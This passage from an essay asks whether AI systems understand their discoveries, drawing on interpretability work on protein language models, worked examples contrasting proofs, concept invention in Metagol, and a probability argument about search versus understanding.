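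They then checked the features against 270 known motifs. For each motif, they chose the feature whose activity best separated amino acids inside the motif from those outside, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary autoencoder, and 114 motifs had a feature that scored above 0.9. Choosing the best of 40,960 features inflates these scores somewhat, although the team reduced chance matches by leaving out motifs with too little data. One feature matched a motif to which an enzyme attaches a phosphate group. Its activity peaked at the amino acid that receives the phosphate, which is more convincing than a score alone.

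The candidates for new biology are among the features that matched nothing. In 6,421 features, the activity formed coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, the length of a typical motif, but only 146 features matched a known motif with a score above 0.9. The rest can't all be undiscovered motifs, because about 400 features, for instance, respond almost exclusively to a single type of amino acid.

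Hou and colleagues suggest that these patterns could lead to discoveries. They used existing laboratory measurements to pick out 1,404 features related to how stably a protein folds. With these features, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations on stability rose to 0.61 on held-out proteins, compared with about 0.43 for ESM2 across the full set. They then designed more stable proteins, but assessed the designs only on a computer. None of this confirms in the laboratory what an unfamiliar feature does.

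Other studies show the same gap between finding a feature and knowing what it means. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 wrote biological descriptions for all 16,384 features taken from ESMC, a newer protein model. A chatbot asked for a description will nearly always supply one, so this is weak evidence that the features are understood. When *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compared features from two models of gene activity with existing databases, 41% to 55% matched nothing. At least 95% of these were active together with features that did match, so most are probably not noise, but the paper cautions that this doesn't yet make them biologically meaningful. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat useful features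 with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms, which seems right.

The podcast Latent Space reports that ESMC's developers validated in the laboratory some of the harder molecules they had predicted. That is evidence that the predictions are good, but it does not confirm a feature in the model, because a molecule can work without anyone knowing which pattern in the model led to it.

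Even features with a known meaning vary in reliability. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, used such features in a protein language model to identify at least 491 structural labels missing from a protein database. *LAMBDA* tested a feature in the DNA model Evo 2 that other researchers had linked to prophages, viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places.

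An ultra-strong test would suit this field well. One group of biologists could study an unfamiliar feature and another only the protein sequences. Both would then predict which mutations destroy a protein's function, and laboratory experiments would show who was right. The researcher quoted in MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* says people could learn new biology this way in the future, when the models are much more powerful.

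### What a correct proof leaves open

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can confirm without laboratory experiments that a proof is correct, but not that anyone has learned why the theorem is true or that the proof contains an idea that will help with other problems.

A school example separates these achievements. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof shows that if the formula holds for some number k, it also holds for the next, because

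k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)².

Since it holds for 1, it holds for every whole number. This is correct, but you have to know the answer before you start. Another proof notices that each odd number is the difference between two neighbouring squares:

2k − 1 = k² − (k − 1)².

When you add up these differences, everything cancels except n², so a student can now see where the answer comes from.

The second idea also carries over to new problems. The difference between neighbouring cubes is

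k³ − (k − 1)³ = 3k² − 3k + 1.

Adding these up in the same way gives n³ on the left and, on the right, three times the sum of the squares plus some terms that are easy to add. Rearranging shows that the sum of the first n squares is n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6. A proof checker would accept both proofs of the original theorem, but only the second contains the idea that leads to this formula.

We can learn more about a system that has proved a theorem by testing whether it can say which step fails if we drop an assumption, and whether it reuses the main idea on a related problem without a hint. If mathematicians study its proof and can then solve problems they couldn't solve before, they have learned something from it. But this doesn't show how much the system understands, since people may find more in a proof than its author did. People can also supply the explanation themselves. Krenn and colleagues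 describe a case in which mathematicians used a hint from an AI system about a relation between quantities in knot theory to formulate and prove new theorems.

A proof can show understanding without introducing a new concept. A student who solves an unfamiliar problem by a standard method may understand it well. Inventing a useful concept is a further achievement, which machines have managed on a small scale. Without the concept "parent", a program needs a separate rule for every sequence of mothers and fathers that links a person to an ancestor. That makes 2ⁿ rules for ancestors n generations back, or eight for great-grandparents. If the program defines a parent as a mother or a father, it needs only three rules for any given n, two to define "parent" and one to link the generations.

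Systems like Metagol can invent intermediate concepts of this kind, but a concept that simplifies a problem for a machine may not make it easier for people to understand. Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students programs with and without the concept "parent", which appeared under a meaningless name. The programs with the concept were shorter, but they didn't help the students in general. The only possible benefit was in the hardest version of the task, which involved great-grandparents.

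"Parent" is also built entirely from concepts the program already had. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) says that getting a machine to transform its own language and invent concepts its designers didn't specify is still an unsolved problem. King helped to build Adam, a robot that in the 2000s formed hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments to decide between them. Adam made real discoveries, and people could read its hypotheses because it stated them in logic. But it worked with background knowledge people had given it.

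### Can search replace understanding?

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems trained by trial and error can create new knowledge rather than merely fill in between familiar examples. One case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. According to David Silver, who led the work, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own, which top players now study. Nobody could have put the new sequences in its training data. If understanding is the ability to succeed on new cases, as Dr Benchmark thinks, a discovery is about the best possible evidence of understanding.

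Dr Decode could answer that natural selection produced eyes without understanding optics. Anything that generates enough candidates and keeps the ones that work will make discoveries. If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with ten possible choices at each. A system that chooses at random will find it about once in 10^50 attempts, so a million attempts will almost certainly fail. A system that makes the right choice 80% of the time will find it about once in 70,000 attempts (0.8^50), so a million attempts will almost certainly include a success. A system that makes the right choice 99% of the time will usually succeed within two attempts.

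So search alone can't find a long proof. The system must also be much better than chance at choosing steps, which takes some knowledge of mathematics. But it may know only which step looks promising next, without grasping the argument as a whole, much as two of the taxi networks chose legal turns without a coherent map of Manhattan. The 80% system and the 99% system could produce the same proof.

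Some sceptics accept that AI systems make discoveries but think these are of a lesser kind. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is superb at working through possibilities implicit in existing knowledge, while the best human scientists create new ways of framing a problem. They may be right about the difference, but they also say that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers report the first kind of work. If that work shows no understanding, then most scientists rarely show understanding either.

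The number of attempts a system needs would be better evidence of understanding than the novelty of its result. A system that proves a theorem on its second try, then proves a related one in as few tries, can probably do more than choose the next step well. To judge this, mathematicians would need to see the failed attempts as well as the proof.
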